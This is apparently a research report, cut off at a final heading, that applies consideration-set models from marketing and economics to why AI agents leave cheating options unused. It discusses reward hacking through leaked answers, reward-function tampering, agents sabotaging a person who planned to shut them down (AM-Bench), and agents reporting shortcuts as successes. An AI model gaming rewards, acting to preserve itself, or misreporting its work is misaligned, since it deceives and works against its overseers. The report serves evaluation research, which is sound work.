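# Consideration sets and whether an AI agent noticed the option it did not take

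## Why might an agent leave an aggressive option unused?

A consideration set is the group of options that someone considers before choosing. Marketing researchers developed the idea to explain why shoppers pass over products they might well have liked, and economists have since built it into general models of choice. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through actions such as running code or opening files, can also fail to consider options that are open to them. An agent sometimes has an aggressive option, one that would raise its measured success by means that the people who set the task would reject. Agents often leave such options unused, and anyone who wants to predict their behaviour in other settings needs to know why.

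In an invented case, an agent is told to raise a test score. It can improve its program step by step, which is the ordinary method (option A), take a shortcut by looking up leaked answers (option B), or report failure (option C). These options make up its menu, which is everything the agent could do in that situation, whether or not it thinks of it. Over 1,000 runs, the agent uses B in 20, an uptake rate of 2%. In the other 980 runs, B is the forgone option.

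Those 980 runs have three possible explanations. Under incapacity, the agent could not have carried out the lookup successfully, perhaps because the answers sit in a file format it usually misreads. Under restraint, the agent considered B and could have carried it out, but rejected it. Under non-consideration, B never entered the agent's consideration set. Different runs may have different explanations, and incapacity and non-consideration can both apply to the same run, since an agent may fail to think of something it would have failed at anyway.

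An observer cannot tell from the choice alone which explanation is correct. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have compared two paths, repeated a stored response to a familiar sight, or followed some local rule, and the observer sees the same turn in each case.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents left the shortcut alone in 42.9% of runs. The same agent sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes did not on tasks with identical structure, which the paper interprets as a sign of a "stochastic tendency". That seems right as a description of the outcome, but the randomness could lie in whether the agent thought of the shortcut or in what it decided after thinking of it. The researchers used a language model to judge whether agents showed awareness of what they were doing, and six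 of the seven agents showed it in at least 88% of the runs examined. However, the agent had taken the shortcut in all of those runs, so the result doesn't explain why agents left it alone in the other 42.9%.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do, at a rate below 1% in environments held out from training. The review attributes the low rate to the rarity of spontaneous generalization rather than to a lack of capability. The models were able to tamper on some occasions, but they may have been unable to on most. The low rate could also mean that they seldom thought of tampering, or that they usually decided against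 it.

### The consideration set in marketing research

Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, trace the idea of a consideration set to John Howard and Jagdish Sheth, who in 1969 used the term "evoked set" for the brands a buyer considers when contemplating a purchase. Later researchers mostly called this the consideration set, but Brown and Wildt (1992), in *Consideration set measurement*, found no commonly accepted definition.

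Much of the early evidence on consideration sets came from an effort to save money. In the early 1970s, companies typically tried out new products in test markets, often at a cost of one to two million dollars each, according to *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009). Researchers built cheaper laboratory versions, with simulated stores and statistical models of choice, and quickly found that the average consumer ignored most of the market, considering only about 4 of 32 deodorants, for example. The models forecast market share accurately only when they limited each shopper's choice to the brands that shopper considered and separately modeled how a new product came to be considered.

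Consumers also consider only a few brands in categories other than deodorant. Hauser and Wernerfelt collected average set sizes for dozens of product categories, from 2 cars in a Norwegian study to about 8 in an American one, in markets that offered between 6 and 47 brands. They also report a 1978 calculation by Hauser, in which knowing which brands a consumer considered accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in a set of choices, and a model of the consumer's preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22%. The 78% can't be assumed to hold for language models, but it shows that an analyst who assumes consumers dislike every product they don't buy can be badly wrong.

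Hauser and colleagues recount that Buick tied with Lexus for first place in a 2008 dependability study, yet about half of American consumers rejected cars from General Motors, Buick's maker, without evaluating them. Improving the cars could not win over people who never evaluated them. Whether rejecting a car by its brand counts as considering it depends on how much noticing "considering" requires. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams (2017) ask more generally whether people eat the same foods and visit the same stores year after year because they like them or because they do not know what else exists.

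### Manski's two-stage model

In 1977 the economist Charles Manski gave the idea a mathematical form that researchers still use. Statistical methods of the day required the analyst to know who was choosing, which options that person had, and which one the person took. Surveys often left out the options not taken, a complaint of Manski's that Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025), in *Marginal stochastic choice*, quote at length. Manski's answer was to treat the set of options itself as uncertain. Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1991), in *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice*, present the model as two stages. A set forms with some probability, and the chooser then picks from that set with some probability. In slightly simplified notation:

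P(i) = Σ P(i | S) × Q(S), summed over every set S that contains option i

Here P(i) is the probability that the chooser takes option i, Q(S) is the probability that the consideration set is exactly S, and P(i | S) is the probability of taking i when the set is S. Sets without i add nothing to P(i), because the chooser never takes an option it is not considering.

Morikawa (1995) points out in *A Hybrid Probabilistic Choice Set Model with Compensatory and Noncompensatory Choice Rules* that a menu of three options allows seven non-empty sets. For the test-score agent they are {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, and four of them contain B. A menu of n options allows 2^n − 1 sets, so ten options give 1,023. This growth made the general model nearly unusable for anything but short menus.

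Suppose, for example, that the agent considers only A in 80% of runs, only A and B in 15%, and all three options in 5%. If it takes B in 12% of the runs where it considers only A and B, and in 4% of the runs where it considers all three, then P(B) = 0.15 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2%. P(B) is also the product of B's consideration probability, which is the chance that B enters the set at all, and the chance that the agent takes B once B is in the set. Here, those are 20% (15% + 5%) and 10%.

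Running the calculation backwards is harder. Azrieli and Rehbeck give a small example in which knowing exactly how often each set comes up is still not enough to work out what was chosen from each one. Suppose each pair from three options comes up a third of the time. One chooser takes a over b, b over c, and c over a, while another does the reverse in every pair. Both take each option exactly a third of the time, so an analyst who has only the totals cannot tell them apart. The example uses sets of available options, but the arithmetic is the same for sets of considered options. With an AI agent, the analyst usually doesn't know the frequencies of the sets either.

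### How a 2% uptake rate breaks down

A shopper who reaches for a deodorant nearly always gets it. An agent that tries to look up leaked answers may fail, so the account of its behaviour needs a third factor:

uptake = P(considered) × P(attempted if considered) × P(succeeds if attempted)

Here, a run counts towards uptake only when the lookup works. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require the stages to be independent. It assumes that the agent cannot attempt B without considering it at least minimally.

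Very different agents can produce the same 2% uptake. The last two columns of the table show what uptake would be if one factor rose to 100% and the others did not change.

| Considered | Attempted if considered | Succeeds if attempted | Uptake | Uptake if B always came to mind | Uptake if attempts always worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 100% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
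| 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 2% | 5% | 4% |

Suppose two agents each use B in 20 of 1,000 runs. If the first considers B in only those 20 runs, it has shown no restraint, because it never thought of B in the other 980. If the second considers B in 200 runs, it has turned B down 180 times and failed to think of it 800 times. In a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, a chooser considers each available option with a fixed probability and then takes the best of those considered. The first agent behaves like this chooser, which may rarely use B even if B is its favourite option.

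An analyst who assumes that the agent always considers every option will misjudge its preferences. If the agent used A in all 980 other runs, it seems to prefer A at odds of 49 to 1. For the agent that considers B in a fifth of runs, the odds are only 9 to 1 when it considers both options. For the agent that considers B in 2% of runs and always uses it in those runs, the odds favor B. Joffre Swait demonstrated a similar error for travel choices in 1984, showing that overlooking people who have only one real alternative biases the estimates for everyone.

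More runs would not help much. With 1,000 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the uptake rate stretches from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and a larger sample would tighten it. The split between the factors would stay as open as before. No factor can exceed 100%, so each must be at least 2%, and without further evidence the consideration probability could lie anywhere between 2% and 100%. Economists call such a quantity partially identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions fix a range for it and not a single value. (A quantity that they fix to one value is identified.)

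### What each explanation predicts

In principle, the cleanest way to distinguish these explanations is to tell the agent that the leaked answers exist. Suppose this message makes B easier to think of without changing its appeal. If the agent had not considered B, it should now choose B much more often. If it was holding back, it should keep refusing at about the same rate. If it was unable to carry out B, it should make more failed attempts but few extra successful ones. The condition is hard to meet, because an agent may take a mention of leaked answers as permission to use them or as a trap.

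Giving the agent longer to search is a less decisive test. Under non-consideration, uptake should rise because the agent has more chances to think of B. Uptake can also rise under incapacity, if the agent uses the time to retry a lookup that went wrong. A log of the agent's actions helps distinguish these two cases because it shows failed attempts. Under restraint, there is no particular reason for uptake to rise unless long deliberation weakens the agent's objection.

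*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which builds tasks where researchers can check for cheating automatically, reports that once a model has hacked in a long run, it almost always hacks again in that run. The paper interprets this repetition as evidence that the hacks are deliberate. The repetition is also roughly what one would expect if the model seldom finds the hack but uses it freely once found. But it could also occur if the model's willingness to cheat differs between runs, with all the repeats coming from the runs in which it is willing.

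Making an agent more able is the change most likely to mislead about why it left an aggressive option unused. If the agent was showing restraint, uptake should stay level as its ability grows. If uptake rises, the agent could have lacked the skill before, or it could have failed to think of the option. An agent that knows it would fail may never try, so better skills can raise attempts as well as successes. Ability may also widen the range of options the agent thinks of. *Consumer Experience and Consideration Sets for Brands and Product Categories*, by Johnson and Lehmann, found that human consumers' consideration sets grew with experience. The larger sets included more unusual alternatives when people were choosing among product categories, but not when they were choosing among brands.

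A fall in uptake of B is no easier to interpret, because greater ability improves option A too. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on held-out tests, and treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the intended work. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the held-out tests because their software worked more generally. An agent that can earn a high score honestly has less to gain from leaked answers, so its uptake of B may drop even if it is no more reluctant to cheat.

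### A maximizer that thinks of few options

The distinction matters most when someone tries to infer an agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A maximizer takes the best option it has considered, while a satisficer, a term Herbert Simon made famous, takes one that is good enough. People worried about aggressive behaviour tend to find satisficers reassuring, and an agent that leaves B unused in 98% of runs looks like one.

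Suppose that A earns 80 points, B earns 100 and C earns nothing. A maximizer that thinks of B in 2% of runs, and only of A and C in the rest, averages 80.4 points. A satisficer that accepts the first option it thinks of worth at least 75 points also averages 80.4 if it thinks of B before A in 2% of runs. Both agents use B 20 times in 1,000 runs, so their records match exactly. Aguiar, Boccardi Chalela and Dean (2016), in *Satisficing and stochastic choice*, warn that satisficing "cannot be easily tested using standard choice data".

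Limited foresight can also make an agent look moderate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes agents that give distant consequences less weight from agents that fail to consider them. A single fixed discount on the future cannot reproduce the behavior of an agent that looks only one step ahead in some decisions and further in others. If B pays off only several steps later, an agent may pass it over because it did not look that far ahead, no matter how much it would value the points.

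If all three options are clearly visible at the start of every run, the maximizer uses B 1,000 times out of 1,000. The satisficer takes the first acceptable option it examines, so it may stay with A but will take B if B is listed first. Only an agent that had been considering B and rejecting it has a reason to keep refusing it. The danger for an evaluator is that the options an agent notices can change after testing. A user may mention the leaked answers, or the agent may find them in a file, and a maximizer that seemed moderate when it used them 2% of the time would then use them every time.

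## What counts as having noticed an option?

To measure how often the test-score agent considered the leaked answers, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as considering them. The training data of most large language models includes text about leaked test sets. If that exposure is enough, the agent considered option B in all 1,000 runs, a consideration probability of 100%. Under a stricter definition, it may have considered B only in the 20 runs where it used B, or 2%. The choice of definition can therefore move the estimate across the whole range that the uptake rate allows.

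At least five different states could pass for "noticing" B:

| State | What it means for option B |
|---|---|
| Stored | The agent could explain, if someone asked, that test answers sometimes leak and that looking them up raises a score. Nothing in this run draws on that knowledge. |
| Active | Something in the run, such as a file called "answers_old", brings the idea into the agent's current computation. |
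| Recognised as available | The agent represents the lookup as something it could do here, with the tools it has. |
| Evaluated | The agent weighs what the lookup would gain, what it would cost, or whether anyone would object. |
| Influential | B makes a difference to what the agent does. The agent might take B, or it might stop work and report the leak. |

An option often passes through these states in order, but it can skip some. If an agent lists the contents of a folder and the answers appear on the screen, its later guesses may drift towards them. The answers then influence the outcome even though the agent never recognised looking them up as an action it could take. An agent can also weigh B carefully and then do exactly what it would have done if B had not existed.

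### What economists mean by "considered"

In the 2021 version of *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use "attention", "awareness" and "consideration" as synonyms. All three mean that a product is in the set from which the consumer picks the best. They also assume that a consumer who considers a product sees all its relevant attributes. Considering a product, in their sense, therefore combines several of the states in the table: the consumer has recognised the product as available, has evaluated it in full, and would have bought it had it been the best. The product need not have influenced the choice, because in a model like this, removing a considered but inferior product doesn't change what the consumer buys.

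This simplification is sensible for predicting what people would buy if they knew about more products. It is riskier with AI agents, partly because the economists' set can shrink for reasons unrelated to attention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl say that limited consideration can result from hidden constraints on what a person can choose. In the laboratory experiment they used to check their method, participants chose from known subsets of ten goods, so a good was missing because the experimenters had not offered it. The mathematics is the same whether an option was unavailable or unnoticed, so an evaluator who borrowed the method could mix runs in which a permission setting blocked the lookup with runs in which the agent never thought of it.

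Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also warn that eye-tracking and search rankings measure inputs to attention, and analysts should treat them as correlates of consideration. The same caution applies to an agent's action log. It can show that the agent opened the folder containing the answers, but this doesn't establish that the agent saw looking them up as an option.

### Content, computation and guidance

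*Before the Choice*, a paper on how a language model might represent a future it does not choose, draws finer distinctions. It separates future-directed content, which is information inside the model about possible later states of the task, from the processing that builds or reorganises that information. It separates both from guidance, which is the information's causal contribution to the final action. For the test-score agent, the content would be the information that a lookup leads to a high score, the processing would be deriving this during the run, and guidance would be the information's effect on what the agent does.

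A model can have content about an option without any fresh processing, because it may already have that content stored. In reinforcement learning, for example, "successor representations" are stored predictions of which states tend to follow from which. An agent with these can choose flexibly without simulating every path when it chooses. The prompt can also supply the content. If a text describes every corridor of a maze, the model's activations may carry traces of the route it did not take. A probe (a small model trained to read information from those activations) may then reconstruct the route even if the model never followed it through.

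An agent can process an option without that processing guiding its choice. *Before the Choice* discusses a 2007 experiment in which Johnson and Redish recorded brain cells in rats that had paused at a decision point in a maze. The cells' activity represented places ahead of the rat, sometimes along one path and then along another. This looks much like working out where each path leads, but the recording alone cannot establish that the rat turned left because of it. A language model could likewise work out where B leads and then use A out of fixed habit.

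The paper cautions that failing to find a representation with a particular instrument, in the cases it covered, does not prove that the representation is absent. Its own experiments, which tried to read unchosen paths from a model's activations, tested only for content.

Even together, these conditions are not enough for a model to have noticed an option. A model could represent the results of looking up leaked answers without representing the lookup as something it could do. Similarly, a reader of a crime novel may work out the results of a robbery with some effort, and may even act differently because of them, without robbing the bank ever being one of the reader's options.

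### What makes something an option for an agent

Smith (2010), in *Practical Imagination and its Limits*, distinguishes two senses of "option". It can mean a course of action that is physically open to someone, or one that the person deliberates about or is psychologically capable of deliberating about. The first sense corresponds to the menu. The second is wider than the consideration set, since an agent may be capable of deliberating about B even in a run where it never considers B.

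Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action. The word "candidate" excludes idle imagining. It also excludes goals and plans, because a person who sees an option has not yet committed to it. An option need not be conscious or feasible. Someone who thinks of visiting the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, not knowing that it will be closed, has still generated an option.

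The unpublished conference abstract *Options as mentalia* addresses the same problem and adds that agents must regard the action as feasible for themselves. An agent can therefore miss an option in two ways. A young person may never imagine becoming a doctor, or may imagine it but assume that it is out of reach for someone like them. Likewise, an AI agent could fail to think of leaked answers, or think of them and wrongly assume that it has no access to them. An agent that makes this mistake has not rejected B on its merits, and discovering that the file is readable could change its behaviour at once. It makes more sense to group it with agents that did not notice B than with agents that refused it.

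Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, starts from a different question, which is what someone ought to do given what they believe. Hedden sets three requirements for options. The agent must be able to take the option, must believe that it can, and must have the same options as anyone with the same beliefs and desires. These requirements are hard to meet together. Suppose Jane, a hiker, reaches a fast creek that she can cross, though she seriously doubts it. Her twin has the same beliefs and desires but is at a creek that she cannot cross. If options are whatever an agent can actually do, Jane ought to cross and her twin ought to turn back, even though their beliefs and desires are the same. If options are whatever an agent believes it can do, an overconfident hiker ought to do something impossible. If options are only what an agent knows it can do, people with the same beliefs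 and desires can again have different options.

Hedden avoids this problem by treating options as decisions. A confident hiker and her equally confident twin can both decide to cross, even if only one will reach the other side. Likewise, two copies of a model with identical inputs can both decide to try the lookup, even if one runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that silently blocks it. The uptake equation separates attempts from successes for much the same reason.

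*Options must be external* (2020) objects that Hedden's requirements leave nobody with any options. It uses thought experiments in the style of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a hidden mechanism would stop a person from deciding otherwise but never has to step in. The mechanism removes an ability without affecting the person's mental state. Anyone could have a mental twin under such a mechanism, so no option can be both within the agent's ability and fixed by the agent's mind alone. The paper keeps the ability requirement and drops the requirement that the mind alone fixes the options. An evaluator does not have to choose between them, because ability bears on the menu and the agent's mind bears on the consideration set. Hedden's account would not settle which options an agent noticed either, since it covers every decision the agent is able to make, whether or not the agent has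 thought of it.

### "Perceived opportunity" in AM-Bench

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent safety benchmark, illustrates the gap between having an opportunity and noticing it. It places agents in 35 workplace scenarios where a harmful action would protect something of value to the agent, such as its continued operation. The benchmark adapts the fraud triangle, a criminological theory that explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. In one scenario, an insurance agent reviewing a claims adjuster's expenses learns that the adjuster wants to shut it down. The agent could delay the payment by flagging the expenses as suspicious.

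The researchers call this opening a "perceived opportunity" but define it as a feature of the situation. They reveal it through emails, records and tools, and can remove it to see what changes. The agent may still not perceive it, so the opening belongs to the menu of available options.

Zhang and colleagues measured awareness separately. A language model read each agent's visible reasoning and judged whether the agent showed awareness of the threat, showed awareness of the opportunity, recognised that using the opportunity would be inappropriate, and gave a reason for what it did. Each of the ten models went through 875 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved properly and showed awareness of the opportunity in 99.7% of them. GPT-5.4 mini behaved properly in 81.5%, but in more than half of those runs (47.8% of the total) the judge found no sign that it had noticed the opportunity. The larger GPT-5.5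 behaved properly in about 95% of its runs, and the judge found no sign of awareness in 29% of all its runs.

The researchers conclude that some models may comply because they do not understand what is at stake. That seems a fair reading of GPT-5.4 mini's record, though not the only one. The judge saw only the reasoning the models wrote out, so a model trained to write little would look less aware than it was. The judge also agreed imperfectly with a human rater on these questions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

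### Four hard cases

Suppose the agent's instructions run to several pages, and one line gives the location of the leaked answers. The agent never mentions the line and uses A. A language model processes its whole prompt, so its activations may well carry some trace of the file. But the agent may not have considered using it, just as a shopper can look over most of a shelf without considering every product there. Printing B in the prompt makes it easier to notice, but an evaluator who assumes the agent considered B in every such run will count some runs as refusals when the agent overlooked B.

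Suppose the agent sees the file, writes that it should not look, and moves on within a sentence. This has to count as considering B, because otherwise the most firmly principled agents would be recorded as showing no restraint. Marketing researchers often draw the line elsewhere, and would say that a shopper who rejects Buick because General Motors makes it has screened the car out before considering it. For an AI agent, even a quick rejection shows that the option came to mind.

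The boundary is less clear when the dislike acts even earlier. Kalis and colleagues argue that options already carry some evaluation when a person generates them, and that motives help determine which ones appear. Someone who dislikes films can read the cinema listings without ever forming the option of going. Training could similarly give an agent an aversion to cheating that keeps B from coming up at all. Strictly speaking, this agent has not considered B, but its values are the reason. A consideration probability can therefore partly reflect preference, and failure to consider an option is not always a mere lapse of attention.

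An agent can also notice an option and later lose track of it. It may notice the answers at step 5 of a long run, put off the decision, and have no trace of them left in its working context when it submits its program at step 400. It considered B at step 5 but not at step 400. Hedden likewise ties options to a time, defining them as the decisions an agent can make then. An evaluator who needs one verdict for the whole run can reasonably say the agent considered B, but not that it rejected B. Suppose the agent notices B in 200 of 1,000 runs, attempts it in 20, turns it down in 120 and loses track of it in 60. Its consideration probability is 20%, and it attempts B in 10% of the runs where it considers it. Restraint explains only 120 of the 180 runs in which it noticed B and did not attempt it.

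In the last case, the agent sees the action but does not see it as cheating. What a chooser has noticed depends on how the option is described. Someone who buys a losing lottery ticket considered buying a ticket but did not consider buying a losing one, though both descriptions fit the same purchase. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a company tells an agent, Grok 4.20, to move its bug reports to a slower system. The old interface still works, and an audit will not record its use. The agent sends three reports through the old interface and explains that this is efficient and follows an approved path. The judge found that the agent was aware of the opening but did not recognise the action as improper.

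Some models often took the harmful action and showed awareness of the opportunity. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 50.7% of its runs, but it took the action and recognised it as inappropriate in only 10.2%. Some agents even report a shortcut as a success.

The description matters just as much when an agent leaves an option alone. The test-score agent might pass over the leaked answers because it thinks they are old data of doubtful quality. This is restraint in the sense used here, because the agent noticed the file, could have used it and decided against it. But it was avoiding what it thought was bad data, and it might well use the file if it learned that the answers were correct. An evaluator who wants evidence that an agent is reluctant to cheat has to check whether it noticed that B was cheating.

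### A working definition

In this report, an agent has considered, or noticed, an option if, before making a choice and while the option was open, it represented the action as something it could do in that situation. The representation can be brief, and the agent need not put it into words. An agent considered option B if it saw that it could look up those answers, whatever it thought of doing so. Saying that an agent considered B "as cheating" means that it also saw the lookup as cheating.

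## Why would a capable agent fail to think of an option?

An agent that could easily look up the leaked answers may still never think of doing so. Thinking of options takes time, and anyone who examined every possible action before choosing would rarely act. People therefore choose from a shortlist, and psychologists and economists have identified several processes that can keep a good option off it.

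### Options that paid off in the past

One way to build a shortlist is to start with what has usually worked. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues distinguish two ways of judging an action. People store a rough average of how well it has gone before ("steak is good"), which they can recall with almost no effort. They can also work out its value in the present situation (tonight's guest is vegetarian), which takes more effort. Morris and colleagues propose that the stored value determines which options come to mind, and that people then choose among those options by working out their present value.

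The researchers tested this in nine experiments with 3,972 participants. In one, they randomly assigned each month of the year a value from 1 to 12 points, separately for each of the 324 people in the analysis. Participants made 132 choices between pairs of months, saw both values after each choice, and earned money for their points. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, and earned more money for better answers. The researchers stressed that the earlier points were irrelevant to this question. Finally, participants listed the months that had come to mind.

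The best answer is May and the worst is February. But people for whom February had earned 12 points were more likely to think of it than people for whom it had earned 1. In the fitted model, a 12-point month had about 40% higher odds of coming to mind than a 1-point month. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it, which depended instead on its third letter. Two similar experiments also found that old points affected which months people thought of. The effect is modest, and the very worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones.

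In a more everyday experiment, people said what they would cook after dental surgery, when they had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything chewy. They rated 66% of the dishes that came to mind as above average in general, but only 49% as above average for that evening. Of the dishes they chose, they rated 85% as above average for that evening.

Morris and colleagues also used a simulation to show why such a crude filter can be useful. The simulated agent had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up stored values took no time, working out an action's present value took 1 unit, and acting took 25. An agent that evaluated every action had time to act only once, though it chose perfectly, while one that relied on stored values alone could act 41 times but often chose badly. Unless stored and present values matched perfectly, the agent earned the most by evaluating between 2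 and 12 options.

If AI agents worked similarly, the test-score agent might have a low stored value for looking up answers, because most of its training tasks had no leaked answers to find. It could then fail to think of option B on the one task where that option would earn the most. This is only an analogy, since the participants were people, but a similar pattern appears across much of the research on human thought. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews that research and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

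### Options that memory does not supply

Whether an option comes to mind depends on more than its value. In *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked 2,811 people to choose a favourite in categories such as fast food chains, fruits and running shoes. Some chose from a printed list and others had to come up with the options themselves. McDonald's, apples and salmon were each chosen by a smaller share of people when there was a list. This could not happen if memory played no part, because people whose favourite was missing from the list would have to choose a listed item instead, which could only add to the listed items' shares. A separate group of 256 people named as many items in each category as they could, and the items chosen more often without a list tended to be the ones this group recalled most easily.

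The researchers then predicted the choices people made without a list. Their model has the same two stages as Manski's, with the set of options drawn from memory. They estimated the first stage from the naming task and the second from the choices people made with a list, without using any of the choices they were predicting. Across the six categories, the model explained an average of 94% of the variation in choice shares. A model that used only preferences explained 69%, and one that used only memory explained 53%.

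Nike and Adidas show why both stages matter. People recalled the two brands about equally often, but only Nike gained much when there was no list. People rarely thought of Adidas without also thinking of Nike, and when they thought of both, they usually chose Nike. Likewise, the test-score agent could often think of B but seldom use it, because it also thinks of A and chooses A instead.

In one model, recall is a walk through a network of associations, in which each item leads to related ones. An agent asked to improve a program may think of bugs, then algorithms, then faster code, without ever thinking of answer files.

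### A familiar solution that blocks a better one

Having one workable idea can make it harder to find another. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet's *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, strong chess players looked for the quickest win from a position with two winning sequences. They all quickly spotted a famous one that took five moves. The other was less familiar and took only three. Every player reported searching for a shorter win, but only half of the International Masters found the three-move sequence, along with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters.

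Those who failed then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the famous sequence no longer worked. All of them found the three-move win. They had been able to find it all along but had not considered it. The researchers estimate that the familiar idea made players perform like people about three standard deviations weaker.

In a second experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of Candidate Masters. The players said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar solution. Their knowledge of that solution seems to have directed their attention to whatever fitted it.

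A familiar idea blocks alternatives only if it is good enough to hold attention. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports a similar study in which the familiar move was sometimes a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices then avoided the move and gradually looked away from it. For the test-score agent, ordinary improvements could block the thought of using the leaked answers for as long as they keep working. If they stall, the agent may think of the leaked answers for the first time, even though its attitude toward cheating has not changed.

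### Search that stops early

Even without fixation, a chooser may stop looking once it finds an acceptable option. Simon's satisficer follows this rule, so the options it would have found later never enter its consideration set.

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) offered people a choice of sums of money written as strings of additions and subtractions. Working out each amount took effort, and participants regularly missed the largest. Most checked the amounts one at a time and stopped when they reached one that satisfied them.

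Final choices alone rarely show whether an agent is a satisficer, which takes the first acceptable option it finds. A satisficer that always searches in the same order makes the same choices as a maximizer that ranks the acceptable options in that order and the unacceptable ones below them. If the search order can vary freely, any choice is consistent with satisficing, because every option could be acceptable and the chosen one could have come first. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, therefore proposed recording people's provisional choices as they think, which shows how the choice improves with further search.

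In an eye-tracking study of choices under time pressure, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) found that people chose well among the items they saw, but an item's value did not influence whether they looked at it early. They looked more often at certain regions of the display. This differs from what Morris and colleagues found, probably because participants in the months experiment had to produce the options from memory. Position may matter more when options are on a screen, and past value when the chooser has to think of them.

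If the test-score agent is a satisficer with a threshold of 75 points, it takes A, which is worth 80, and never considers B, which is worth 100. If the threshold rises to 90, A is no longer enough, so the agent keeps looking, finds B and takes it. Its ranking of the two options has not changed.

### Language-model agents with long lists

Language-model agents also investigate few of the options available to them, at least in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built. An assistant agent shops for a customer who wants, for example, a particular Mexican dish and outdoor seating. It can search for restaurants, message the agents that represent them, and pay. The researchers varied the number of search results from 3 to 100, and most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted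 all of them, but contacting more businesses did not generally lead to better purchases.

Customers also did worse when their agents received more results. Going from 3 to 100 results reduced customer welfare (the value of what they received minus the price) by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made replying fast 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer.

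These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search more widely. The results are also better evidence of what agents investigate than of what they notice. Bansal and colleagues use "consideration set" for the search results, which are closer to what this report calls a menu. An agent that reads a restaurant's description and dismisses the restaurant has considered it, even if the agent never sends it a message.

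*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), a more controlled experiment, gave language models questions with between 5 and 160 listed answers, only one of them correct. Accuracy fell as the list grew, and padding the prompt with irrelevant text did not reduce it comparably. When the researchers moved the correct answer further down the list, the models became less likely to pick it because they were more likely to keep an earlier choice. The researchers call this early-option dominance. With 160 answers, splitting the list into small groups or combining the models' picks from several shuffled lists raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two datasets.

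Most of the models were small and open. The prompt also listed every candidate, so the experiment tested how well models compare options and did not require them to think of any. It does suggest that an agent could read the leaked file's name at the end of a long directory listing and give it almost no weight.

### Reinforcement learning and actions never tried

An agent may also fail to think of an option because it never tried that option during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more probable. If the model never looked something up during those attempts, training cannot directly reward it for doing so.

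A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose a model chooses among a few actions, each with an adjustable score, and that an action becomes more probable as its score rises relative to the others. In the standard method, called a policy gradient, the average push on B's score is:

push on B = P(B) × (reward for B − average reward)

If A earns 80 points, B earns 100, and the agent uses B in 2% of runs and A in the rest, the average reward is 80.4 and the push is 0.02 × 19.6, or about 0.39. If the agent uses B once in a million runs, the push is about 0.00002. That figure is an average over runs with and without B, and 10,000 training runs would have only about a 1% chance of including B at all. An agent can therefore finish training with a strong preference for points but no habit of looking up answers.

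Penalties have the same limitation. If the agent never tries B during training, training never penalizes B, so the agent's clean record does not show that it was taught to avoid cheating. Training can still affect B indirectly. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so rewards for one shortcut can make a different one more likely. This may be how the models in Denison and colleagues' experiment came to rewrite their own reward functions.

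Once a lookup occurs, training affects both how often the agent thinks of an option and how often it chooses it. Suppose the agent considers B in 20% of runs, attempts it in 10% of those, and always succeeds. Each successful run contains both the idea of B and the decision to use it, and the reward applies to the whole run. If training can adjust the log-odds of each step separately, the expected gradient for considering B is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 times the difference in reward between B and A. The gradient for attempting B once considered is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 times that difference. The two are almost equal, so rewarding B makes the agent more likely both to think of it and to use it. Punishing B teaches the agent partly to refuse B and partly not to think of it.

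### Did DeepSeek's training change preferences or ideas?

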